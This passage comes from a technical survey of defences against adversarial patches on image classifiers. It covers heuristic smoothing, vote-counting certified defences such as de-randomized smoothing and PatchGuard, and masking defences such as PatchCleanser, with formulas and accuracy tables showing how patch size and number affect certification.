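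Some defences set their threshold from the image itself, and a large patch can shift it. Sharma, Munz and Narayan (2023), in *Assist Is Just as Important as the Goal*, divide the image into 64 blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, score the contrast in each, and mask those that score above

Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1),

where a quarter of the blocks score below Q1 and a quarter above Q3. Suppose that clean blocks score 2 and patch blocks score 10. If the patch fills four blocks, Q1 and Q3 are both 2, the limit is 2, and the defence masks all four. If it fills 20 blocks, or 31% of the image, Q3 rises to 10 and the limit to 22, so the defence masks nothing. The patch is no longer an exception in the image.

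The defence's performance also depends on block size. Sharma and colleagues found that 7-pixel blocks led it to mask too much of the clean images, while 112-pixel blocks diluted the patch until it no longer stood out. Blocks of 28 pixels worked best for patches covering 5 to 6% of the image, and the researchers note that the best size depends on the expected patch size. A defence can thus depend on patch size without stating it as an assumption. The researchers also found that smoothing lost accuracy as the number of patches rose from one to four, although the total share of the image covered by patches rose as well.

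A defender can respond to larger patches with stronger damping, but this lowers accuracy on clean images because it also removes more of the real edges. When Naseer and colleagues raised λ from 1.5 to 2.3, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points for a 2% patch and 14 for a 4% patch, while clean accuracy fell by about 1.7 points.

Finding the patch does not recover the part of the image it covers. To test this problem separately, Hayes gave a repair method the exact location of the patch. The method fills the gap from the edge inwards, using the surrounding pixels. The table shows the share of attacked images for which VGG-19 recovered the correct label with this method and with the full defence, which has to find the patch and then only blanks it.

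| Patch share | 2% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location known, area repainted | 99.2% | 93.4% | 88.0% | 68.5% |
| Location unknown, area blanked | 98.0% | 93.4% | 67.2% | 15.3% |

At 25%, about three in ten images were still misclassified even when the patch was located perfectly. The much lower figure in the second row suggests that finding the patch was the greater problem, though some of the difference may come from blanking the area instead of repainting it.

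Splitting a patch makes it harder to find but can make the damage easier to repair. Removing a patch of 32 by 32 pixels leaves a gap whose centre is about 16 pixels from the nearest intact part of the image, while removing four separate patches of 16 by 16 leaves gaps whose centres are only about 8 pixels away. A defender who could reliably locate all the pieces might therefore do better against a distributed patch than against a single square of the same total area.

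### The case for using them anyway

Speed is the strongest argument for these defences. On one graphics card, Xu and colleagues processed the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in 12 minutes with PatchZero, compared with 8 minutes for the classifier alone and 758 minutes for PatchCleanser. The method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues takes 0.034 seconds per image on an ordinary processor. Devices with little computing power may be unable to run slower defences, and researchers continue to design defences for them, such as *PatchBlock*.

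These methods also tend to score higher than certified defences against known patches. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured 79.1% accuracy for their method against Brown and colleagues' patch, compared with 35.0% for de-randomized smoothing and 31.0% for PatchGuard. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two certified defences give up accuracy in return for a guarantee.

Defenders also argue that camouflage weakens an attack. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues made a patch match the average brightness and variation of ordinary parts of the image, it lowered an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy only from 78% to 73%. Dutta and Zhang's invisible patch avoided this loss of strength, at least when it covered 14% of the image, and fooled an undefended ResNet-50 in 99.5% of cases.

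Some appearance-based methods have withstood adaptive attacks better than smoothing and watermarking did. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) covers object detectors, which locate objects in an image as well as naming them. In its tests, adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC but had little effect on another defence, PAD. DIFFender also held up fairly well, because the random steps in its diffusion model make an adaptive attack harder to compute.

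Naseer and colleagues recommended placing smoothing between a detector and a classifier trained to resist attacks. Used this way, it can stop an attacker who reuses a published patch without knowing about the defence. An attacker with full access to the classifier may need little extra effort. Dutta and Zhang made their invisible patches in about 19 seconds per image on a single graphics processor.

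## Limiting how many votes a patch can change

An attacker can make a patch look like anything, but the threat model limits how much of the image it covers. Certified defences can rely on that limit alone. Most of them combine many votes, each computed from a small part of the image. A small patch overlaps few of these parts, so it can change few votes, whatever it contains. If the correct label has a larger lead than the patch could erase, no patch of that size can change the outcome.

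### Interval bounds

The first certified defence against patches, by Chiang and colleagues, did not use votes. It calculates the range of values that each unit of the network could take under attack. For a patch in a given location, every pixel inside it may have any value from 0 to 1, and every pixel outside it keeps its known value. If the inputs z of a layer lie between l and u, and the layer computes Wz + b, its outputs lie within

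W(u + l)/2 + b ± |W|(u − l)/2,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For example, suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + c, where a and b are pixels in the patch and c is an outside pixel with the value 0.5. The midpoint is 0 and the half-width 2.5, so the output lies between −2.5 and 2.5. The defence repeats this calculation through every layer. If the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no patch in that location can change the label. A certificate requires this to hold for every location.

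The ranges are often too wide because the method treats units as if they varied independently. If two units both equal the same patch pixel, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep the ranges narrow, which made it less accurate. Against a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10, their largest network had a certified accuracy of 30.3% and a clean accuracy of only 47.8%.

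The method is also slow because each possible patch location needs its own pass through the network. A 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10 needs 784 passes, and a 32×32 patch on ImageNet needs 37,249. Training a small CIFAR-10 network on all locations took 45.8 hours of GPU time and gave 22.0% certified accuracy, while training on ten random locations at a time took 0.8 hours and gave 18.6%. Training the largest network on all locations would have taken almost 15 days, so the researchers used only sampled locations. They concluded that the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

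Interval bounds work well when the patch changes shape. The largest network was trained on square patches but still certified 29.0% of CIFAR-10 images against straight lines of 25 pixels.

### One vote for each band

De-randomized smoothing, by Levine and Feizi, works on ImageNet because it needs no calculation inside the network. It makes one copy of the image for each column of pixels. Each copy, called an ablation, keeps a vertical band of width s that starts at that column, and hides the rest. A band that runs past the right edge continues from the left edge, so an image w pixels wide has w bands. A network trained on these bands classifies every copy, and the label with the most votes wins. The defence can count every vote because there are only w bands, whereas an older method used votes based on randomly chosen pixels, which allow too many combinations to count.

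Consider a square patch of side m whose left edge is in column i. It occupies columns i to i + m − 1, and a band that starts in column j occupies columns j to j + s − 1. They overlap only if j lies between i − s + 1 and i + m − 1. The number of votes the patch touches is therefore

Δ = m + s − 1.

In the worst case, all of these votes move from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner loses Δ votes and the runner-up gains Δ, so the lead shrinks by 2Δ. The result is safe if the lead is greater than 2Δ. (A fixed rule for breaking ties also protects some labels with a lead of exactly 2Δ, which the calculations below ignore.)

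CIFAR-10 images have 32 bands, and bands four pixels wide worked best. A 5×5 patch touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 16 votes to be certified. Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of the images this way, with 83.8% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, certified accuracy was 13.9% and clean accuracy was 44.6%.

The formula also explains the near-zero results that Metzen and Yatsura obtained with wide, flat patches. A patch 24 pixels wide touches 27 of the 32 votes on a CIFAR-10 image, so no certificate is possible. A patch 12 pixels wide touches 15 votes, so the winning class must lead by more than 30 votes to be certified.

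Allowing the network to abstain can help. Levine and Feizi's network voted for every class that scored above a threshold, so it could cast several votes or none. On MNIST, where many bands are entirely black, this raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference.

### Small receptive fields and masking

Running a network once for every band is slow, but a convolutional network can produce many local votes in a single pass. It computes a grid of features, each from a limited region of the image called its receptive field. In ResNet-50 this region is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image, so a patch can affect most features wherever it is. In Xiang and colleagues' PatchGuard experiments, a patch covering 3% of an ImageNet photograph raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4%.

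PatchGuard instead uses BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 in which many of the 3×3 filters are replaced by 1×1 filters. The main version has receptive fields 17 pixels wide, spaced 8 pixels apart, which gives 26 × 26 = 676 features on a 224-pixel image. If r is the width of a receptive field and d the spacing, a patch of side m can corrupt at most

k = ⌈(m + r − 1) / d⌉

features along each axis, where the brackets mean rounding up. With r = s and d = 1, this is the formula for bands. A 32-pixel patch gives k = 48/8 = 6, so it can corrupt 36 of the 676 features, or about 5%.

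Small receptive fields are not enough, because an ordinary network averages its features, and a few corrupted features with huge values can dominate the average. Clipped BagNet, a defence from 2020, squeezes every local score into the range from −1 to 1. PatchGuard removes suspicious scores altogether, in four steps:

1. For each class, set negative local scores to zero.
2. Find the k×k window in which that class has the highest total score.
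3. Remove this window and add up the remaining scores.
4. Return the class with the highest remaining total.

Let t be a wrong class's total score outside the patch's window, and e the total that the attacker creates inside it. The defence removes the highest-scoring window, whose total e′ is at least e because the patch's window is one of the candidates. This leaves the wrong class with t + e − e′, which is at most t, so the attacker gains nothing by creating large scores.

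The attacker can reduce the correct class's scores to zero in the patch's window, and the defence then removes that class's highest-scoring remaining window. If the sum of its remaining scores is greater than t for every wrong class and every patch position, the image is certified.

Masking can certify images for which counting the lead is too cautious. Xiang and colleagues give an example with 11 votes in a row, in which every third vote is wrong:

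right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right.

Suppose the patch can change any three neighbouring votes, and the right label leads eight to three. The counting rule requires a lead of at least six, so it gives no certificate for this lead of five. However, any three neighbouring votes include a wrong one, so the attacker can change only two right votes, and the right label still wins six to five. With masking, the right label keeps at least four votes and the wrong one at most two, so the image is certified.

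On ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 26.0% of images against a 2% patch, compared with 7.1% for Clipped BagNet. Much of the gain came from how Xiang and colleagues trained the network, masking its strongest evidence for the right class. Without this masking during training, certified accuracy was 13.3%.

PatchGuard gives no guarantee against patches larger than the size the defender set the mask for, so a mask set for 2% patches certifies nothing against 3% patches. Using a larger mask lowers certified accuracy only slightly, at least on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Certified accuracy there against a 1% patch was 89.0% with a mask made for 1% patches and 87.1% with one made for 3% patches.

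### Tighter counting and better votes

BagCert, by Metzen and Yatsura, also uses small receptive fields but keeps the votes. For each patch position, it assumes that every vote the patch could touch goes to the rival label. The original label is safe if its lead among the untouched votes is greater than the number of touched votes. In the example with 11 votes, the untouched votes split six to two, so the label is safe because its lead of four is greater than the three touched votes.

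This rule certifies every image that the 2Δ rule certifies, and some others. For the same network, it raised certified accuracy by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet. BagCert also trains the network directly to give the correct class a large margin over the others. Its best version on CIFAR-10 had 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against 5×5 patches, and took 43 seconds to run the certification check on all 10,000 test images.

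The largest improvement came from replacing the convolutional network that produces the votes with a vision transformer. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) made this change and kept the bands and counting rule of de-randomized smoothing. A vision transformer divides an image into small squares, called tokens, and can relate any token to any other in every layer. It can leave out tokens that are completely hidden in an ablation, so it runs faster than a convolutional network, which has to process the hidden part too. The transformer was also much better at recognising objects from a narrow band.

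The table compares results on ImageNet for single square patches. Most of the numbers are from Salman and colleagues, who also retrained the original type of network and improved its results by stopping training earlier. PatchGuard's three certified results come from three versions, each configured for one patch size.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
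|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| De-randomized smoothing, original ResNet-50 | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| De-randomized smoothing, retrained ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% |
| BagCert | – | – | 22.9% | – |
| PatchGuard | 54.1–55.1% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| Smoothed vision transformer (ViT-B) | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |

The transformer more than doubled the certified accuracy of the retrained ResNet-50 against 2% patches, with the same bands and rule. Part of the gain comes from the transformer's larger size, but a smaller transformer similar in size to ResNet-50 still reached 31.6%. Better votes give the winning class a larger lead, so more images pass the test even though a patch can still affect the same number of votes.

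### The effect of size and number

In the main setting of Salman and colleagues, an image has 224 bands, each 19 pixels wide and giving one vote. A square patch of side m overlaps m + 18 bands, so it can change at most m + 18 votes. If gaps of at least 18 columns separate several squares, no band overlaps two of them, and the limit for all the squares is the sum of their individual limits.

| Patches | Share of the image | Votes touched | Lead must exceed |
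|---|---|---|---|
| One of side 23 | 1% | 41 | 82 |
| One of side 32 | 2% | 50 | 100 |
| One of side 39 | 3% | 57 | 114 |
| Two of side 23 | 2% | 82 | 164 |
| One of side 64 | 8% | 82 | 164 |
| Three of side 23 | 3% | 123 | 246 |

Enlarging a single patch from 2% to 3% of the image lets it affect only seven more votes, but splitting the 2% patch into two separate 1% patches lets it affect as many votes as one square covering 8% of the image.

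With three 1% patches, the required lead is larger than the total number of votes. The attacker can touch 123 of the 224 votes, enough to give a wrong label the majority even if every vote on the clean image was right. BagCert's more careful counting does not help, because only 101 votes are out of reach. A better classifier does not help either, since the calculation already assumes a perfect one.

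The positions of the patches matter as well as their number. Three patches stacked in the same columns can change only 41 votes in total, as many as one patch. A certificate has to cover the worst arrangement, so this helps only if the threat model excludes patches side by side.

For a single square, a certificate is possible only if 2(m + 18) is less than 224, so the largest side is 93 pixels, or 17% of the image's area. This agrees with the tests in which de-randomized smoothing certified no images once the patch was 96 pixels wide. Such a patch touches 114 votes, so the winner would need a lead of more than 228, but there are only 224 votes. Levine and Feizi's own ImageNet setting, with 299-pixel images and 25-pixel bands, has a limit of 125 pixels, which is nearly the same share of the image's width (42%). The voting scheme therefore causes the fall to zero, which would occur even with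 a perfect classifier.

Below this limit, certified accuracy falls as the patch grows because the winning class needs a larger majority. If all the other votes go to one rival, the winner needs 163 of the 224 votes against a 32-pixel patch, 195 against a 64-pixel patch, and practically all of them against a 93-pixel patch.

The same calculation gives the largest pieces against which a certificate is possible for each number of patches.

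| Number of separate squares | Largest side in pixels | Total share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 17% |
| 2 | 37 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 19 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 9 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 6 | none | none |

The limit falls so quickly because each piece touches at least s votes, however small it is. A single pixel lies in 19 bands, so six well-separated pixels, about 0.01% of the image, touch 114 votes and rule out a certificate.

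Six altered pixels may not fool the classifier in practice, because the proof assumes that an attacker can change any vote whose band contains even one altered pixel, although the other 4,255 are unchanged. Real attacks are weaker. When Metzen and Yatsura attacked BagCert, the patch usually changed the votes centred on or near it, but votes whose receptive fields it barely touched were much harder to change. The true accuracy against a few scattered pixels may therefore be high, but vote counting cannot prove it.

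### Narrower bands

A defender could use narrower bands so that each patch can change fewer votes. With bands one pixel wide, three 1% patches can change only 69 of the 224 votes, and a certificate is again possible if the winner leads by more than 138. The largest single square patch that can be certified against rises from 93 to 111 pixels wide. However, it is hard for a network to recognise an object from a strip one pixel wide.

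The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for one 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10 validation images, and the calculated number of votes that two such patches could change.

| Band width | Clean accuracy | Certified, one patch | Votes touched by two patches, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6% | 50.9% | 10 |
| 2 | 77.7% | 54.1% | 12 |
| 3 | 81.7% | 56.8% | 14 |
| 4 | 84.0% | 58.1% | 16 |
| 8 | 90.7% | 52.9% | 24 |

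Four-pixel bands work best against one patch, but two patches can then change half of the votes, which makes a certificate impossible. Three-pixel bands lower clean accuracy by only 2.3 points, but they require a lead of more than 28 out of 32 votes. One-pixel bands reduce the required lead to more than 20 votes but lower clean accuracy by 11.4 points. They also lower certified accuracy against a single patch, because each vote is less accurate and this outweighs the benefit of exposing fewer votes to the patch.

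Tests with one small patch can even favour wider bands. When Salman and colleagues widened the bands from 19 to 37 pixels for their largest transformer on ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.2%, while certified accuracy against a 2% patch barely changed, from 38.3% to 38.2%. But the wider bands also reduce the widest single patch that can be certified from 93 to 75 pixels, and they rule out a certificate against two 1% patches, which can then affect 118 votes.

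Using fewer bands does not help either, because a patch can still touch about the same share of the votes, and rounding can increase that share. Salman and colleagues kept only every tenth band, which made the defence about ten times as fast. Away from the edges of the image, a 23-pixel patch can then touch up to five of the remaining bands, as many as a 32-pixel patch. Certified accuracy was 36.9% for both sizes, compared with 43.8% for the smaller patch when all the bands were used.

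### Votes from blocks and small fields

Bands are vulnerable to patches placed side by side because each band runs the full height of the image. Square blocks avoid this, but a block has to be large for a network to recognise the object in it. A square patch of side m touches (m + s − 1)² blocks of side s. Salman and colleagues found that 75 pixels was one of the best block sizes for ImageNet. At that size, a 32-pixel patch touches 106² = 11,236 of the 50,176 blocks, or 22%, the same share as with 19-pixel bands. Three separate 23-pixel patches can touch 56%, so again no certificate is possible. Blocks also gave lower certified accuracy than bands against a single patch, by up to 5 points for the largest transformer.

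Much smaller regions raise the limit on patch size. With BagNet's 17-pixel receptive fields, three 23-pixel patches can corrupt at most 75 of the 676 features, or 11%. If each feature cast one vote, an attacker using a single patch would need one more than 128 pixels wide to control half the votes. PatchGuard, which benefits from these small regions, certified 50.7% of ImageNette images against a 96-pixel square, a size at which 19-pixel bands cannot certify any. Its performance fell to the level of guessing only at 192 pixels, when the patch reached every receptive field.

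PatchGuard as designed cannot use this advantage against separate patches, because it removes only one window for each class. Xiang and colleagues suggest treating several patches as one large region, but this leaves little of the image if the patches are far apart. They also suggest removing the highest-scoring individual features, wherever they are. The bound on the wrong classes would still hold, but the right class would lose more evidence. With three 23-pixel patches, the right class could lose 75 features to the attacker and its 75 strongest remaining features to the defence. Xiang and colleagues expect certified accuracy to fall but give no measurements.

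Small receptive fields also reduce clean accuracy. On ImageNet, BagNet without a defence classifies 56.5% of images correctly, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. Xiang and colleagues varied the field size on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 192 pixels. The clean accuracies below are for the version configured for the smallest patch.

| Receptive field | Clean accuracy | Certified, 0.4% patch | Certified, 2.4% patch | Certified, 6.2% patch |
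|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 pixels | 89.8% | 61.0% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| 17 pixels | 84.5% | 63.8% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| 9 pixels | 75.7% | 62.4% | 51.7% | 37.5% |

Against the smallest patch, the field size hardly affects certified accuracy, so a defender would choose a larger field for its higher clean accuracy. Against the largest patch, the smallest field certifies nearly twice as many images as the largest, but its clean accuracy is 14 points lower. Xiang and colleagues' PatchCleanser avoids this trade-off and reaches higher accuracy by letting the classifier use everything outside the masks.

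## Masking the whole patch

Masking hides one area of the image and lets the network use everything else, whereas vote counting gives the network only a small part of the image at a time. Masking works with any ordinary classifier that can still recognise partly hidden objects. If the defender knew where the patch was, one mask over it would stop the attack, because nothing the attacker had painted would reach the network. Since the defender doesn't know, masking defences try masks in different positions across the whole image.

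A set of masks M covers a list of patch regions R if

for every region p in R, some mask m in M contains every pixel of p.

If at least one mask covers the whole patch, applying that mask to the attacked image gives the same result as applying it to the clean image, whatever the attacker paints. The difficulty is working out which masked copy that is.

### Raising an alarm when a minority agrees

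Minority Reports, a defence by McCoyd and colleagues, only detects attacks. It slides a grey square across the image one pixel at a time and classifies the image at every step. Against a 5×5 patch on a 28×28-pixel MNIST digit, the square is 7 pixels wide and has 22 positions along each axis, which gives a grid of 484 predictions. Because the square is two pixels wider than the patch, it completely hides a patch in the interior of the image at nine positions, which form a 3×3 block in the grid.

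On a clean image, nearly all the predictions normally agree. A successful patch changes most of them but has no effect on the nine, which keep the original label. A compact group of predictions that agree with each other and differ from the rest is therefore a sign of attack. The simplest version of the defence works as follows:

1. Examine every 3×3 block in the grid. If all nine predictions agree, count one vote for their label. Otherwise, count no vote.
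2. If all the votes are for the same label, return it.
3. If there are votes for two or more labels, raise an alarm.

If the patch causes even one vote for a wrong label, that vote conflicts with the vote from the block where the square hides the patch, and the defence raises an alarm. If the patch causes no such votes, the defence returns the correct label. The defence certifies a clean image when every block votes for the correct label. A single block without a vote prevents certification, because the patch might lie there and leave no vote for the correct label elsewhere.

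The argument does not cover patches near the image border. In the grid that McCoyd and colleagues describe, the square never extends beyond the image, so it hides a patch in the corner at only one position instead of nine. The attacker might then control at least one prediction in every block, which could eliminate every vote for the right label. The same problem affects any patch less than two pixels from an edge. Adding a two-pixel margin around the image would solve it.

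The full version replaces unanimity with a threshold. It discards the lowest of the nine confidence scores for a label, averages the other eight, and counts a vote if the average is high enough. A lower threshold produces more certificates and more false alarms. The table lists clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, for 5×5 patches at three settings. A false alarm on a clean image counts as an error.

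| Dataset | High threshold | Medium | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 43.8% | 90.6% / 62.1% | 78.8% / 77.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 93.9% / 42.0% | 93.0% / 69.4% | 85.4% / 84.3% |
| MNIST | 99.4% / 64.2% | 99.0% / 75.8% | 95.1% / 94.9% |

McCoyd and colleagues trained the network on images with a randomly placed square blanked out, so that it could classify partly hidden images. They found the defence extremely ineffective without this step. Accuracy on whole CIFAR-10 images was 92.5% with or without this training.

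Moving the mask one pixel at a time takes too long on ImageNet, so Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports there with a much smaller set of larger masks. Against a square patch covering 2% of the image, it certified up to 74.3% of the images for detection. Clean accuracy at that setting was also 74.3%, so about a quarter of clean photographs caused a false alarm or received a wrong label. When they adjusted the alarm to keep clean accuracy near 84%, the certified share fell to about 60%.

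### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues designed to return a label every time, uses the same kind of mask set twice:

1. Apply each mask to the image separately and classify every copy.
2. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the most common one. Apply every mask in turn on top of the first mask, and classify the results. If they all agree, return their label.
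4. If no copy passes step 3, return the most common label from step 1.

Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog makes the network output "cat". The defence makes 36 copies of the photograph, each with a different mask. One mask might cover the patch, so that the network labels that copy "dog". Another might cover half the patch and lead to "fox", and the the other 34 copies might still be labelled "cat". A majority vote would return "cat". In the second round, the "dog" copy contains no adversarial pixels, so it is still labelled "dog" under every additional mask, and the defence returns that label. The "fox" copy fails because one of the second masks covers the whole patch and changes the label to "dog".

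This works only if the network copes with two masks at once. Xiang and colleagues call the condition two-mask correctness. If F is the network, x the clean image and y its true label, it requires

F(x hidden by m and m′) = y for all masks m and m′ in M,

including the case where m and m′ are the same mask. Their theorem states that if M covers R and the network has two-mask correctness on x, PatchCleanser returns y for every image in A(x), the set of images the attacker can produce.

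To prove it, let m* be a mask that hides the whole patch. A copy with m* as its first mask contains nothing from the attacker, so it gets the right label, and adding any second mask leaves that label unchanged. A copy with some other first mask gets the right label as soon as m* is the second mask. PatchCleanser can return a label in three ways:

- **All the first-round labels agree.** One of those copies used m* and has the right label, so the shared label is right.
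- **A copy passes the second round.** One of its second masks was m*, which gave the right label. Since all the labels agree, they are all right.
- **No copy passes, and the defence falls back on the most common label.** Suppose that label were wrong. The copy that used m* would have a different label, so it would enter the second round, where every label would be right. The defence would already have returned it, which contradicts the assumption.

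The proof makes no assumptions about the patch's content or the network's internal structure. The patch can be non-contiguous, as long as at least one mask in the set covers all of it.

A clean image usually needs only the first round, which takes 36 predictions. An attack can force the defence to examine up to 35 masked copies in the second round, raising the total to as many as 1,296 predictions. An attacker who cannot change the label can therefore still slow the defence down. Xiang and colleagues also describe an alternative second round in which the worst-case number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks. It has the same certified accuracy but slightly lower clean accuracy.

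PatchCleanser reduces clean accuracy only slightly. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, it reached 83.9% when configured for patches covering 2% of the image, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network.

### How much the masks hide

A mask that moves in steps of several pixels has to be larger than the patch, or a patch could lie across the boundary between two positions and escape both. If the step is s pixels and the patch is p pixels wide, the mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For an image n pixels wide and k positions along each axis, Xiang and colleagues set

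s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1,

where m is now the width of the mask. With six positions along each axis of a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch gives s = ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and m = 64. The mask is twice as wide as the patch and hides four times its area. The table extends the calculation to other sizes and sets it beside the measured certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Patch | Share of the image | Mask | Two masks hide at most | Certified accuracy |
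|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23×23 | 1% | 56×56 | 12.5% | 66.4% |
| 32×32 | 2% | 64×64 | 16% | 62.1% |
| 39×39 | 3% | 69×69 | 19% | 59.0% |
| 64×64 | 8% | 90×90 | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112×112 | 25% | 130×130 | 65% | 20.5% |

The share of images labeled correctly under two masks matters because a certificate requires the right label for every pair of masks. In the last row, two masks at opposite corners overlap slightly and leave about a third of the image visible. The network still labeled one image in five correctly under every pair.

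Certified accuracy therefore falls gradually as the patch grows. Voting with 19-pixel bands cannot certify any images once the patch exceeds 93 pixels, even with a perfect classifier. Masking has no such fixed limit while some of the object remains visible, so a network that is better at recognising partly hidden objects would certify more images at every size in the table. But at 192 pixels, one mask hides 77% of the image, and even clean accuracy was down to 0.1%.

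Using more masks reduces the surplus area by making each mask smaller, but a mask must still be at least as large as the patch. For a 32-pixel patch, masks could in principle shrink from 64 pixels to 32, with one mask for each of the 37,249 possible positions, but this would create about 694 million pairs to check. For a 112-pixel patch, the gain would be small even with a mask for every position, because two masks the size of the patch can still hide half of the image.

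Using fewer masks makes the defence faster but less robust. In its quickest configuration, PatchCleanser took 79 milliseconds per image instead of 672, but certified accuracy against a 2% patch fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

### Several pieces at once

PatchCleanser extends to several patches without a new proof. If the attacker may use K patches, the defender replaces each single mask with a combination of K masks, so that at least one combination hides all the patches. The first round tries every combination. To certify an image, the classifier must predict the correct label when any two combinations are applied together, which can mean as many as 2K masks.

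The number of predictions grows very quickly. The table starts from 36 masks.

| Pieces | Combinations in the first round | Pairs of combinations | Different images with 2K masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 630 | 630 |
| 2 | 630 | 198,135 | 58,905 |
| 3 | 7,140 | 25,486,230 | 1,947,792 |

A program that went through all the pairs would need about 198,000 predictions for two pieces and 25 million for three. Many of these would be repeats, because masks A and B followed by C and D produce the same image as A and C followed by B and D. The last column counts each image once, but leaves out images on which some masks coincide. Those are fewer and also need checking.

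An undefended vision transformer classified about 192 images per second in the PATCHCURE experiments of Xiang and colleagues. At that speed, the predictions in the last column would take about 3 seconds per photograph for one piece, 5 minutes for two and nearly 3 hours for three. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against two pieces could take almost six months on one graphics card, although the check can stop at the first wrong label. Ordinary use would also be slow. If the defender allows for three pieces, each clean image needs 7,140 predictions in the first round.

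The additional masks also hide more of the picture. The next table repeats the certified accuracies that Xiang and colleagues measured on 500 ImageNet photographs and adds mask sizes calculated by assuming six positions along each axis.

| Patches allowed | Largest mask for one piece | Masks at once | Hidden at most | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% square | 56×56 | 2 | 12.5% | 68.2% |
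| One 2% square | 64×64 | 2 | 16% | 63.2% |
| Two 1% squares | 56×56 | 4 | 25% | 45.8% |
| Any rectangle up to 1% | 41×224 | 2 | 37% | 49.8% |

Splitting the 2% patch doubles the number of masks but barely shrinks the mask that each piece needs, which explains much of the loss of 17 percentage points. For rectangles, the loss comes from the longest shape. A strip 5 pixels high and as wide as the image needs a mask 41 pixels high, and two of these hide more than a third of the photograph.

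With 500 images, sampling error is about ±2 points, so the drop for two squares is real, but the difference between the last two rows may be noise. The effect was weaker on easier datasets. When two 1% squares replaced one 2% square, certified accuracy fell from 91.2% to 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.6% to 89.2% on ImageNette. In all these tests, the defender knew how many pieces to expect and how large they could be.

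Xiang and colleagues did not test four pieces, but the same arithmetic applies. Four squares, each 16 pixels wide, also cover 2% of the image. Each needs a 50-pixel mask, almost ten times its own area, and eight such masks can hide 40% of the photograph. There are about 30 million ways to place them. The defender can reduce the hidden area only by making more predictions. With 144 masks instead of 36, each mask would be only 33 pixels wide and eight would hide 17%, but the number of arrangements would rise to about 3.8 trillion.

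If the attacker uses more pieces than the defender allowed for, some adversarial pixels can remain visible under every combination of masks. The proof then no longer applies, however small the pieces are.

### Training the network on the worst masks

The certificate depends on how well the network classifies masked images, so better training can raise certified accuracy without changing the algorithm. PatchCleanser trains its network on images with two randomly placed squares of 128 by 128 pixels masked out. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained this way still failed on some masked images in which a person could easily recognise the object.

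Greedy Cutout instead trains the network on masks chosen to cause high classification error. Finding the worst pair among 36 masks would take 666 predictions per training image, which is too slow. The method therefore finds the single mask that causes the highest error, keeps it in place, and then searches for the worst second mask, which takes 71 predictions. A further version first searches nine large masks and then tries only the smaller masks inside the worst of these, which reduces the number to 26.

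Against a 3% square on ImageNet, better training raised certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3% with 36 masks, and from 52.5% to 57.7% with nine masks, each 100 pixels wide. Nine masks with better training therefore came within 0.4 percentage points of 36 masks without it, which matters for a defender who lacks the compute for the larger set.

Saha and colleagues kept the threat model of a single square patch. Better tolerance of masks should also help against larger or more numerous patches, since certificates for those depend on the same tolerance, but they did not measure this. Some images cannot be certified with any training method, because a pair of masks covers the whole object.

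### Masking features to save time

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the entire network again for each masked copy. PATCHCURE, by Xiang and colleagues, runs the first layers once, applies the masks to their output, and reruns only the remaining layers for each mask. This is safe only if the first layers have small receptive fields, so that a patch affects only some of the features. PATCHCURE therefore modifies a vision transformer so that its tokens, each representing a 16×16-pixel square, exchange information only within small groups.

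The balance between speed and accuracy depends on where the network switches from one part to the other. These results are for a square patch covering 2% of the image on ImageNet. None of them use extra training data, which is why PatchCleanser's score is slightly below 62.1%.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended vision transformer | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
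| PATCHCURE, fastest version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PATCHCURE, intermediate version | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| PATCHCURE, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

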